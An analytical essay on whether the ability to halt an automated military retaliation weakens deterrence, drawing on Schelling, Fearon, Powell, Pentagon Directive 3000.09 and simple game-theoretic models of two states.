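# Does an easy way to stop automated forces weaken deterrence?

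## What does it mean to be able to stop an automated retaliation?

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to take some action by threatening a response. For most of its history, a person had to order that response. Computers can now detect an attack, choose targets and release weapons, so a government that automates its retaliation has to decide who can stop it and how easily. Letting many people stop it may make the adversary doubt that the response will come, but a system that nobody can stop may start a war because of a faulty sensor.

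Armed forces are already organising around weapons of this kind. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command will deal with unmanned warfare in general, and retaliation is only one possible use of its forces. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although some news reports have suggested that it does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

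### Why an adversary may doubt a threat

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) borrows a definition from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in which a state deters an opponent by persuading him that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Deterrence therefore depends on what the opponent believes, and even a state with a huge arsenal can't deter an opponent who is sure it will never fire.

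Compellence means using a threat, or harm that continues until the target complies, to make an adversary do or stop something. A warning not to cross a border is deterrence, while an ultimatum to troops who have already crossed it is compellence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Delegating Destruction* that scholars generally think compellence is harder, partly because everyone can see that a target that complies has given in. A state that refrains from attacking can always claim that it never meant to attack.

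Both practices need credibility, which is the probability an adversary assigns to the threatener carrying out the threat if defied. A threat to retaliate is hard to make credible because its purpose is to prevent an attack, and that purpose is gone once the attack has happened. Suppose one state attacks another and leaves most of the victim's cities standing. Striking back will not undo the damage, and if the attacker has kept weapons in reserve, it may bring a second and worse attack. A victim that considered only what it could still win or lose would not retaliate. The attacker can work this out beforehand and attack, expecting no response.

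How much this matters depends on the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz call it irrational to use nuclear weapons against a state that can reliably hit back with its own. But they accept that nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland, and they say the real scholarly dispute is about threats that go beyond self-defence. That seems right. A government that has just lost its capital may retaliate out of rage, or its officers may simply follow standing orders, so no attacker can count on the survivors to calculate coolly. Retaliation is more doubtful when the attack is small or falls on an ally, because the government that must decide still has nearly everything to lose. One proposed solution, which the economist Thomas Schelling made famous, is for the state making the threat to give up its ability to back down, and a machine looks like a convenient way to do that.

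### State A and State B

State A has built an automated force and ordered it to strike back if State B attacks. B knows about the force and knows that some number of people in A can stop it. Does knowing that the force can be stopped make B more likely to attack?

Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people often confuse the official classes of autonomy. The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, separates them by whether an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An automated force is a body of autonomous weapons with a standing order to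 attack when a given trigger occurs. It need not be nuclear, and its software may follow fixed rules or may have learned from data, since Schwartz and Horowitz count both as automation.

Sacks works through a conventional case that resembles A and B. A defender sets up a naval blockade with autonomous weapons, programs them to engage any foreign craft that comes within a set distance, and tries to let the approaching fleet know this. Sacks sorts the possible outcomes by whether the weapons would perform as intended and whether the message got through. A defender can bluff successfully with untested weapons, or have excellent weapons and still leave the attacker uncertain.

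A stop affects deterrence only through B's beliefs about it. If A secretly keeps a stop, or secretly removes its last one, B's estimate of the threat does not change, so deterrence does not change either. B may even suspect a hidden switch in a system that has none, and A would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

Halt authority is the right and the technical means to stop an automated force before or while it acts. A holder is any person or office that has it. A general who has the right to stop the force but whose radio is jammed does not have halt authority. Neither does a technician who knows the password but has no right to use it, though B might reasonably worry about what the technician could do, or hope to benefit from it. The mechanism is popularly called a "kill switch", as in the title of Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025), a public debate over whether people or AI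 should have the final say over such weapons.

### When a stop can act

An automated force is easiest to stop before anyone switches it on, when no sensor has detected anything and nobody is in a hurry. American policy puts a good deal of weight on this stage. Its official phrase, "human judgment over the use of force", does not mean that a person must approve each attack, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Being able to refuse deployment does not help with an error that arises a month later, when the system is running.

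Leaving the force off also has a drawback, because B will fear it only to the extent that B expects A to turn it on in time. Sacks suggests that a state can show determination by openly switching its weapons to autonomous operation during a confrontation. If so, openly switching them back presumably sends a signal too, and A will have to consider how B interprets it.

The next opportunity to stop the retaliation comes after sensors have reported an attack and triggered the response, but before the weapons leave. The holder of the switch can still prevent any harm if the report is a false alarm, but if the attack is real, this is exactly when B would most like A to hesitate. The holder may have only minutes, or less, to work out whether the attack is real. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that computers may act too quickly for people to notice and correct a mistake.

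On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, took it for a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Soviet retaliation still needed a human order, so Petrov could prevent it by doing nothing. If the system had launched automatically on the warning, he would have needed the authority to halt it and would have had to use that authority.

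Whether an attack can be stopped after launch depends largely on the weapon. A bomber can turn back, and so can a drone while its radio link holds, but a ballistic missile can't. A command to destroy the missile in flight would allow a late halt, but an enemy who learned to send it could disarm the whole force. Directive 3000.09 does not mention recalling a munition in flight. Its nearest provision covers "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. That could mean stopping an attack already under way, although some of the shots may have landed.

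### How many people, and for how long

Suppose twelve officers in A can each stop the force alone. This is a widely held halt. If all twelve must agree instead, stopping the force is harder than it would be with one officer in charge. So B learns very little from hearing that twelve people are involved unless it also knows how many of them must agree.

If twelve people can each halt the retaliation, B can hope that at least one of them will lose his nerve, act on his conscience or take a bribe. If only one person can halt it, B has only that person's character to assess. But that person may be asleep or out of contact when a false alarm arrives, and a real attack may kill him. The extreme case is an irrevocable system, which nobody can stop from responding to its trigger once A has switched it on.

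The ability to stop an automated retaliation need not belong to the military. A company that supplies a weapon's software might be able to disable the weapon from its own offices. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security, requires that contracts prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. This would take that ability away from vendors, or at least make them get approval before using it.

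The holder's action may either cancel the retaliation or pause it. A cancellation withdraws the order to strike, so A must make a new decision if it wants to retaliate after all. A pause delays the order but leaves it in place, and it needs a default for when the time runs out. If the force resumes unless somebody cancels, B has gained a delay. The pause is close to a cancellation if the force instead waits until somebody restarts it. The American directive has elements of both. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to either terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

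### Why stopping is usually easier than starting

Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give trained operators clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, it also requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Several nuclear states have separately made some public commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons.

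Putting an autonomous weapon into service takes much more than shutting one down. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need. The comparison is loose, because those officials approve a type of weapon while the operator shuts down a particular system on a particular day, but the difference is still clear.

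A mistaken launch is usually worse than a mistaken pause. Schwartz and Horowitz bring up the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped around a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon. If a holder in A pauses the force by mistake, A can recheck its sensors, see that the attack is real and strike some minutes late.

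That argument does not hold in every case. If B's missiles are about to destroy A's force on the ground, those minutes may be all the force had left. Point defence has the same problem on a smaller scale, and the directive allows for it. Weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks can skip the special senior review, provided that they engage only equipment and that an operator supervises them. The Pentagon has made these weapons easier to approve while keeping the operator's power to stop them. A force that stopped at every doubt would be very safe but useless, and the Pentagon concedes as much in its definition of failure, where reducing the risk of unintended engagements does not mean "never engaging targets".

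This wording may change. President Trump told the Pentagon in a memorandum to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Small Wars Journal gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September 2026. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. A rule also doesn't guarantee a working switch. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons projects, do not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. An adversary judging how easily A could stop its force would want to examine the equipment and the people, not just the published policy.

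### Two predictions

Suppose A gives more people the authority to halt its automated retaliation, and B finds out. B might doubt that A would retaliate and become more likely to attack. B might instead fear A less, feel less pressure to strike first, and let the crisis ease.

Both could be true, depending on what B wants. If B wants A's territory, it will see the new holders as a chance to seize it unpunished. If B wants nothing from A but fears that A's machine will go off by mistake, the same holders will reassure it a little. A may not know which kind of government it is facing.

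## Why might keeping the power to stop weaken a threat?

Schelling argued for giving up one's own choices in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He was writing about American promises to fight the Soviet Union on behalf of allies, but his argument is also the main reason to expect B to be pleased to hear that officers in A can stop the retaliation.

Schelling, too, thought that a threat to defend one's own country needs little to make it credible. He wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia in response to a Russian attack on France. His advice is for governments whose adversaries expect them to reconsider after an attack.

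### Burning the bridge

Suppose an army has a river behind it and an enemy in front. If there is a bridge, the enemy may keep advancing because he expects the army to see retreat as better than fighting. If the army burns the bridge, it can only fight, so the enemy has to decide whether he wants a battle. Burning the bridge removes the option the enemy was counting on, without making the army any stronger.

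Schelling thought the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had done something similar by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island the Communists wanted. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

American defence officials at the time wanted the country to have plenty of options for responding to an enemy move. Schelling agreed, but added that "certain options are an embarrassment", meaning those that look too attractive in an emergency. He blamed most failures of deterrence on such options, which an adversary had spotted and the United States had neglected to close off.

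His evidence for this sweeping claim is a handful of cases, including the Berlin Wall. The Western powers had clearly committed to defending West Berlin, but their commitment to the city as a whole was vague. When the Wall went up, they decided that their obligations did not require them to use force. Schelling guessed that the Soviets had probably expected this, and his guess seems fair.

A government can't make its threat believable just by announcing that it has no options left. Schelling worried that the Soviets would expect the Americans to think it over and find a way to give them "one more chance". He concluded that a state must get into a position where it cannot hold back, or where holding back would do it too much harm. His example of the second was the small American garrison in West Berlin. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but he thought that no American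 government could have let their deaths go unanswered. The president would still have had the authority to do nothing, but using it would have been ruinous for him.

An officer with a halt switch can easily give B one more chance, and he loses nothing by doing so unless A has attached a penalty to stopping.

### Who has the last clear chance

Schelling also borrowed the doctrine of the "last clear chance" from accident law. Under this doctrine, if there was a time before a collision when only one party could still prevent it, that party is responsible. Schelling argued that when both sides in a confrontation dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges for its opponent to have the last clear chance to prevent it.

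He illustrated this with a protester who lies down in front of a bulldozer. Neither the driver nor the protester wants the protester to die. As long as the protester has time to roll clear, the driver may keep going to see whether he does. Once the bulldozer can stop faster than the protester can get out of its way, only the driver can prevent the death, so the threat becomes fully credible.

If A can still stop its automated force, it is like a protester who can still roll clear. Once B attacks and A's sensors report it, the force prepares to fire, and the people who can stop it have the last clear chance to prevent a much larger war. B has already done what it wanted and can leave that choice to them. If nobody can stop the force, B has the last clear chance, before it attacks. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a state could use automation in this way by making known that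 any attack on its homeland defence systems would trigger nuclear escalation.

Schelling had already argued in *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that someone who threatens that he may act is also saying that he may not, and so admits that he has "kept the power of decision". His opponent can then guess that he won't want to hurt himself in order to punish someone else. If he lets the offence pass, he confirms the guess and weakens his next threat.

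"Our force will retaliate unless one of our officers stops it" is a threat of this sort. Schelling made an exception for threats whose outcome is partly outside the threatener's control, but those threats work differently.

### The argument as a game

In a simple version of the problem, B moves first and either attacks or does nothing. If B attacks, A's force prepares to retaliate, and someone in A may have the power to stop it. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

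| What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| B does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B attacks and A halts the retaliation | −4 | 3 |
| B attacks and A retaliates | −10 | −10 |

A loses 4 if it absorbs the attack. It loses 10 if it retaliates, because B then strikes again with its remaining weapons.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last decision. If A can halt the force, A makes that decision. Stopping the force gives A −4 and letting it continue gives A −10, so A stops it. B can foresee this, so it expects 3 for attacking and 0 for doing nothing, and it attacks. A ends up with −4, even though its force could have inflicted a loss of 10 on B.

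Without the halt, A has nothing left to decide. B gets −10 if it acts and 0 if it does nothing, so it does nothing, and A gets 0. A does better with fewer choices, and the terrible retaliation never takes place. Schelling wrote that arranging to have to carry out such a threat would not be crazy, as long as the other side understood the consequences and could control itself.

Those conditions are demanding, since B has to know that A has removed the halt, and B's leaders have to be able to restrain their own forces. The game also assumes that the trigger works perfectly, so it leaves out the main danger of removing the halt. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere.

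Slantchev also works through a crisis in which either side can escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5. In the solution he finds most reasonable, each side has a 20 per cent chance of escalating and gets −0.2 on average. But if one side first makes it impossible for itself to back down, the other has to choose between −1 and −5, so it gives way and the committed side gets 1.

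This works for only one side. Slantchev warns that both sides have a reason to commit themselves as fast as possible, and that each may learn of the other's commitment too late. If B also has a force that nobody can stop and A removes its own halt, both could end up with a payoff of −5 in Slantchev's crisis.

### Is automation a way of tying hands?

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to show that they are serious. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. That money is spent whether or not the adversary attacks, so it gives them no extra reason to fight later. They can also tie their hands by making it worse for themselves to back down. Fearon was thinking of "audience costs", the political damage that a leader suffers at home for making a threat and not carrying it out.

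The money A spends on an automated force is a sunk cost. B may conclude from the expense that A cares a great deal about the disputed territory. But once B has attacked, that spending gives whoever has the power to stop the retaliation no reason to let it go ahead.

Removing the halt ties A's hands more tightly than audience costs would. With audience costs, a prime minister could still back down if she accepted public disgrace, but she couldn't stop a machine that has no halt. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) counts automatic commitments among five tools for tying hands, along with alliance treaties and small "tripwire" forces abroad.

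An automated force that can be halted commits A more than an ordinary force does, but less than an automated force that can't be stopped. If the holder can stop it in private and without penalty, A has hardly committed itself at all. But the force will strike unless someone stops it in time, whereas an ordinary force waits for an order. B has to allow for the possibility that the holder is asleep or can't decide, which makes the threat a little more credible even though A can still call it off.

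Military measures often both cost money and make fighting more attractive. Mobilising an army, for example, is expensive but improves the army's chances of winning. Slantchev (2005) models both effects in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Bringing an automated force to full readiness would presumably have both effects too.

Governments could also use automation to sink costs on purpose. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) suggests algorithms that would assess the state's resolve and then show it by taking costly steps, such as using up ammunition and equipment without causing casualties. A state could do this and still have people decide whether to retaliate.

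Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs when they can, even though tying their hands locks them in and makes war more likely. Leaders never bluff with either kind of signal in his models, but they sometimes do in Slantchev's. Reiter argues that governments have mostly ignored Fearon's advice and would rather sink costs, because they fear having to fight the wrong war.

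### Would the holder really stop?

B attacks in the two-stage game because it expects the holder to prefer −4 to −10. Suppose instead that the holder is so furious that hitting back is worth an extra 7 to him. Retaliating then gives him −10 + 7 = −3, which is better than −4, so he lets the force fire. B foresees this and doesn't attack, so the halt doesn't weaken A's deterrence even though it still works.

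With these numbers, the power to stop the force doesn't weaken the threat as long as the person who holds it has reasons to retaliate that are worth more than 6 to him. If any one of twelve officers can stop the force, this has to be true of all twelve.

A sense of duty could be enough to commit forces to fight. Schelling describes a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it. They were to assume that any order to stop was false, even if it came in the government's name. They were also to keep resisting if the enemy threatened to bomb the country in return. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that if the country came under attack, any instruction not to fight was enemy propaganda.

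These orders nearly removed the power to stop, without using any machine. Schelling thought they were mostly meant for discipline and morale, but might also have made resistance more credible. He added that such measures could be "quite dangerous". For example, an officer who follows the Norwegian directive to the letter will ignore a genuine ceasefire.

Reputation gives a government a less emotional reason to respond. Schelling believed that the United States had to react to a Soviet challenge in one place or the Soviets would not believe that it would react elsewhere. If it let them have California, he argued, they would have reason to expect that it would not fight over Texas.

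Slantchev is more cautious. He says reputation works only if the state cares enough about the future and expects to deal with its opponents for a long time, and if its conduct in one dispute affects what they expect in others. A country that has lost an outpost may well meet those conditions, but one that has lost most of its cities hardly does. So reputation may give a holder a reason to respond in the smaller cases, where rage is less likely to provide one.

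The attack may also continue. The figure of −4 applies only if B strikes once and stops. If B is going to keep firing until A has lost 10 anyway, the holder saves nothing by halting the force, and retaliating might at least destroy some of the launchers that B has yet to use. A usable halt therefore weakens A's threat most when B's attack is small and clearly over, so an intelligent B would keep its attack small and make it obvious that no more was coming.

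People also fail to stop machines because they trust them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to rely on it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). So B can't assume that A's officers will use their halt. The case is only a rough guide to retaliation, though, because the operators were using a defensive weapon in the middle of a war. An officer who knew he was about to start a much bigger war would probably look harder for a reason to stop.

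### Khrushchev's rockets and Kennedy's warning

Leaders on both sides of the Cold War sometimes spoke as if their response would be automatic. In June 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American politician Averell Harriman that he would end Western rights in Berlin. If the Americans started a war over it, he said, "we may die but the rockets will fly automatically". The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* contains this quotation, taken from notes by Harriman's companion. Harriman later wrote in *Life* that Khrushchev's colleagues chorused "automatically", but the notes on this part of the conversation don't mention that.

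The French general Pierre Gallois admired the outburst and thought that Khrushchev understood deterrence very well. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling accepted that such a performance might intimidate somebody, but he thought the United States should get something "a little less idiosyncratic" for the $50 billion a year it spent on defence. He argued that a government that has to look responsible can't keep looking impetuous about its most important decisions. He also suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles to fire at Washington at the time. The threat was also weak by Schelling's own standard, because Khrushchev had given Harriman no evidence that the automatic rockets existed.

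Kennedy made a similar declaration during the Cuban missile crisis. In his address of 22 October 1962 (published by the US government as *President Kennedy Announces the Cuban Naval Blockade*), he said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, "requiring a full retaliatory response". Less than six months earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had explained a strategy of controlled and flexible response. Launching everything in response to one missile would probably have contradicted that strategy.

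The strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter read the statement more mildly. They thought Kennedy was promising to respond to a missile fired at a neighbour as he would to one fired at the United States, which left him room for a limited strike. Schelling answered that this was still a threat of nuclear war, and one that a government would more readily carry out on impulse than after reflection. But he did not find the threat entirely incredible, and he thought Kennedy might have meant it.

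Kennedy had not automated anything and could still have held back. But Schelling believed the speech made full-scale war after a single nuclear explosion somewhat more likely, because officials would have treated it as policy. He also thought a promise of restraint would not have removed the danger, since even a responsible government finds it hard to "guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance". Similarly, B may know that A can halt its forces and would be wise to do so, but still not be sure that anyone will.

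## Can the risk of losing control deter while a stop remains?

Not knowing whether anyone in A would use the halt may be enough to frighten B. Schelling built a theory on this kind of uncertainty in *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*. He thought a government could make a believable threat without promising to carry it out by saying, in effect, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". The last part is essential because an opponent who is sure that the government would prefer peace is less reassured by this if something outside the government's control might start the war anyway.

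### Where the uncertainty comes from

Schelling counts false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, mischief and misread intentions among the sources of uncertainty. He also thought even orderly governments could surprise themselves, because the people who take part in a big decision disagree about what matters and what the enemy wants. A decision made in a hurry may depend on who happens to be in the room. An officer acting on delegated authority can't reproduce what the president would have decided after consulting everyone.

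Suppose the Soviets noticed that American forces went on alert whenever Moscow put pressure on another country, and that alerts made accidents more likely. Soviet pressure would then raise the risk of war, even if Washington would never have chosen to fight over that country. Schelling pointed out that this threat could exist without anyone intending it. The threat would also remain after a crisis that ended peacefully, because avoiding war once would not show that the alerts were safe.

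A government can't create a risk of losing control by announcing it. Schelling joked that nobody can tell the enemy he was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. The government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending more troops or introducing a new kind of weapon.

### Threatening a small risk

Strategists often described the American troops in Europe as a trip wire that would either set off a general war or not. Schelling preferred to imagine a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off the war, with the daily risk growing as the enemy moved from one to the next. He offered the opinion that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky, but he gave no evidence of what the Soviet leaders had feared.

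Threatening only a risk of war has an advantage if the enemy turns out to be unable to stop, perhaps because his advance has too much momentum or his allies ignore him. A government that has threatened certain war must then start it or lose credibility. If it has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it. But the enemy has the same chance, so Schelling warned that "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it".

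Small risks are even more useful for compellence. If two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to drown them both unless his companion rows, his companion won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat instead, his companion may well row, but only if the boat is really in danger of tipping over.

Schelling's ideal device for this was a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has some chance, known to the Russians, of setting off a total war. The owner shows them that the box will keep running until they meet his demands and that he can do nothing to stop it. The probability has to be small, because the danger starts at once and the Russians need time to comply. Even a small risk adds up if they are slow. At 1 per cent a week, the chance of war reaches nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year.

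The Russians can stop the box by complying, but its owner can't stop it. Schelling noted that making the box more automatic might therefore make it less dangerous, because the Russians would have less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, adds that a state may lose less prestige by backing down when the danger comes from something outside both parties than when it comes from the other side's will.

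### Putting a switch on the box

Suppose the owner adds a switch that turns the wheel off. While the wheel is on, the danger is real and he shares it. But the Russians may now wait for him to lose his nerve and turn it off, so he has given up some of his advantage. Schelling still thought it was better to start a risk one could call off than to do nothing and lose by default.

A catch that blocks the explosion after the wheel has landed on war would weaken the threat much more. If the catch always works, the owner can let the wheel spin forever without risk, so the Russians can ignore the threat.

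A's halt could work like either of these. If A can only switch its force off before an alarm, B still has to fear what happens while the force is on. If an officer can also step in after a false alarm, and always recognises the false alarm in time, the force can't start a war against the wishes of A's leaders. B then only has to consider what those leaders would choose.

The officer will sometimes be too late to stop forces that act at machine speed. Suppose one crisis in twenty produces a false alarm, and he stops four false alarms out of five. The risk of an unwanted war in each crisis then falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A is much safer and B has much less to fear, but some danger remains for both. Johnson expects AI to make the officer's job harder. Tools meant to give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, and so more time to think, may also speed up the fighting and leave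 them less time.

Schelling was not recommending that governments build accident-prone weapons. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, from the same year, he asked for strategic forces that would not have to go off when the warning lights started flashing. His chapter also says that the likelihood of accidental war should generally be as low as possible. He wanted strategists to recognise a danger that was already influencing their enemies. But the safer forces he asked for would presumably weaken that influence, which is awkward for his position.

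### Two directions of chance

Twelve officers who can each stop A's force mostly hinder A from making a threat that leaves something to chance, even though they make the outcome harder for A's leader to control.

Johnson distinguishes positive control, which lets nuclear forces fire when the proper authority orders it, from negative control, which keeps them from firing otherwise. Hackers defeat positive control if they block a genuine launch order, and they may defeat negative control if they fake an incoming attack. Either failure adds chance to a crisis, but B would welcome a failure of positive control and dread a failure of negative control.

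In the game between A and B, B gets 3 if it attacks and A halts the retaliation, and −10 if A retaliates. If A's leader would rather let the attack pass, B expects to gain 3 by attacking. A one-in-ten chance that the force fires anyway would lower B's expected gain to 1.7, which makes attacking less attractive but isn't enough to deter B.

Now suppose A's leader is determined to retaliate, so that B expects −10 from attacking. A 30 per cent chance that one of the twelve officers stops the force improves this to −6.1. This uncertainty is just as real, and A's leader has just as little control over it, but it makes attacking less harmful to B.

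Schelling thought the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing" worked only if the enemy was not guessing about the threatener's own motives. If a government has troops so close to a neutral country that it may be unable to stay out of a fight there, the enemy has reason to worry.

The twelve officers also reduce the kind of risk that helps deter, because any of them may catch a false alarm. If each independently had an even chance of acting in time, all twelve would fail in only about one in 4,000 false alarms. They probably wouldn't be independent, since they might all rely on the same faulty display or jammed network. Even so, adding holders makes an unwanted war less likely and a failure to retaliate more likely, and B benefits from both.

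### Powell's contest in running risk

In most of Schelling's examples, one side creates the danger. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a crisis in which two states face a growing danger together and each decides how much of it to bear before giving in. He defines a state's resolve, R, as the largest risk it would run to prevail.

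Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the cost of giving in and *d* the cost of disaster. A state that would prevail by running a risk *r* gets *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* on average, and it gets −*s* if it gives in. The two are equal when the risk is

R = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

If a state values prevailing at 5, giving in at −5 and disaster at −95, its resolve is 10/100, or 10 per cent. Resolve rises with the stakes and falls as the possible disaster gets worse.

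Powell compares the crisis to an unusual auction. The state that bids more risk wins, but both states have to run the amount of risk that the loser bid. A crisis therefore occurs only when it is uncertain which state will hold out longer. If everyone knew which state was more resolute, the other would back down before a crisis began, since it would otherwise run a risk and still lose.

States in this model run far less risk than their resolve, the most they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Bidding up the risk further would make that state somewhat more likely to win, but would also make disaster more likely.

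In Powell's brinkmanship, either state can always end the crisis by giving in, but neither can stay in it without risk. A's ability to switch its force off as part of a concession is consistent with this. But if A's officers could catch every mistake while A stood firm, the force would add no danger, and any remaining risk would have to come from elsewhere, such as pilots, ships or B's own weapons.

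An imperfect halt might leave both A's leverage and its safety unchanged. Powell cites a result by Barry Nalebuff that the total risk the states run doesn't depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous, because they quit sooner if the danger grows faster. By the same reasoning, if officers caught most false alarms, the danger would grow more slowly and both sides would hold out until they had run the same risk as before. The effects probably wouldn't cancel out so exactly, because long crises harm states in other ways and no government can measure the risk of war precisely enough to offset a better halt. Powell also leaves out any way for a state to change the pace of the crisis. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that leverage falls in proportion to the number of accidents prevented.

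### The danger to A

A's own government also faces the danger. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a challenger who may try to take something and a defender who may give it up or fight. Any war between them can turn nuclear by accident, and the risk is greater when launch decisions are automated or decentralised. A higher risk makes war worse for both sides. This helps deter the challenger, but it may also make the defender unwilling to fight, and a challenger who foresees this will go ahead.

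A reliable way to halt the machine could therefore strengthen A's threat in some cases. If A's leaders fear their own machine so much that they would surrender a province to avoid a crisis, B may doubt their promise to resist until they make the machine safer. This applies only where A must choose to enter the fight, not where the force starts fighting automatically and A can only choose whether to stop it.

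Schram also finds that a state may become more aggressive in response to the danger. A short war leaves less time for accidents, so it can make sense to use overwhelming force to finish quickly. He thinks this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. B could respond to A's risky machine in the same way.

In a rival account, coercion depends much less on the risk of losing control. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary by threatening a conventional operation that would succeed within the escalation limits the state wants to observe. A state with such an option could keep a very reliable way to stop its forces and still have something to threaten. Older models of brinkmanship were poorly suited to testing this idea because, as *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) points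 out, they gave military strength almost no role.

### Can leaders keep control and still be unpredictable?

In a 2023 article, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott objected that Schelling and his successors had left out the people who decide. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false missile warnings. Nobody had planned these events, but none of them could start a nuclear war until someone decided to respond with nuclear weapons. Pauly and McDermott think chance gives a state leverage because a leader facing such events may decide badly.

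They describe three mechanisms. The first is accidents, which surprise a leader but leave him to choose the response. The second is poor self-control, when a leader panics, wants revenge, or acts on a false alarm or a mistaken idea of the enemy's intentions. The third is poor control of others. A subordinate may use weapons without permission or under authority the leader has delegated, and the enemy may escalate after a limited attack.

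Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope, on which a climber may slip and drag down the person roped to him. Pauly and McDermott instead compare it to a cliff with ledges. A climber who falls lands on a lower ledge, where she can decide whether to climb back up or jump.

Pauly and McDermott make an exception for a doomsday machine that already exists, since it would need no further decision. An automated force that can be halted is an intermediate case. After a false alarm, war follows unless somebody chooses to stop it, so that person's emotions and biases matter. An angry officer may let the retaliation go ahead, while a frightened one may stop it even though the attack is real and the leader wants to strike back. Research that Pauly and McDermott cite suggests that anger makes people accept more risk and fear makes them more cautious, so B would want to know which emotion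 A's officers were likely to feel.

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that time pressure pushes people towards quick, emotional judgements when they most need careful ones. She is especially worried about authoritarian leaders who surround themselves with loyalists, because nobody will tell them they are wrong. If such a leader is the only person who can halt the forces, he may not do so, even if the halt works perfectly.

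### Would the adversary notice?

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) contains three responses to the article and a reply. In it, Marika Landau-Wells points out, in effect, that A gets no leverage from ways of losing control that B can't imagine. She also argues that a risk of mechanical failure that exists with or without a threat is irrelevant to coercion. If A's sensors fail just as often in quiet times as in a crisis, B can't make itself safer by behaving well. Deterrence depends only on the extra danger that B creates by attacking or threatening, so A could prevent those everyday failures without losing any deterrence.

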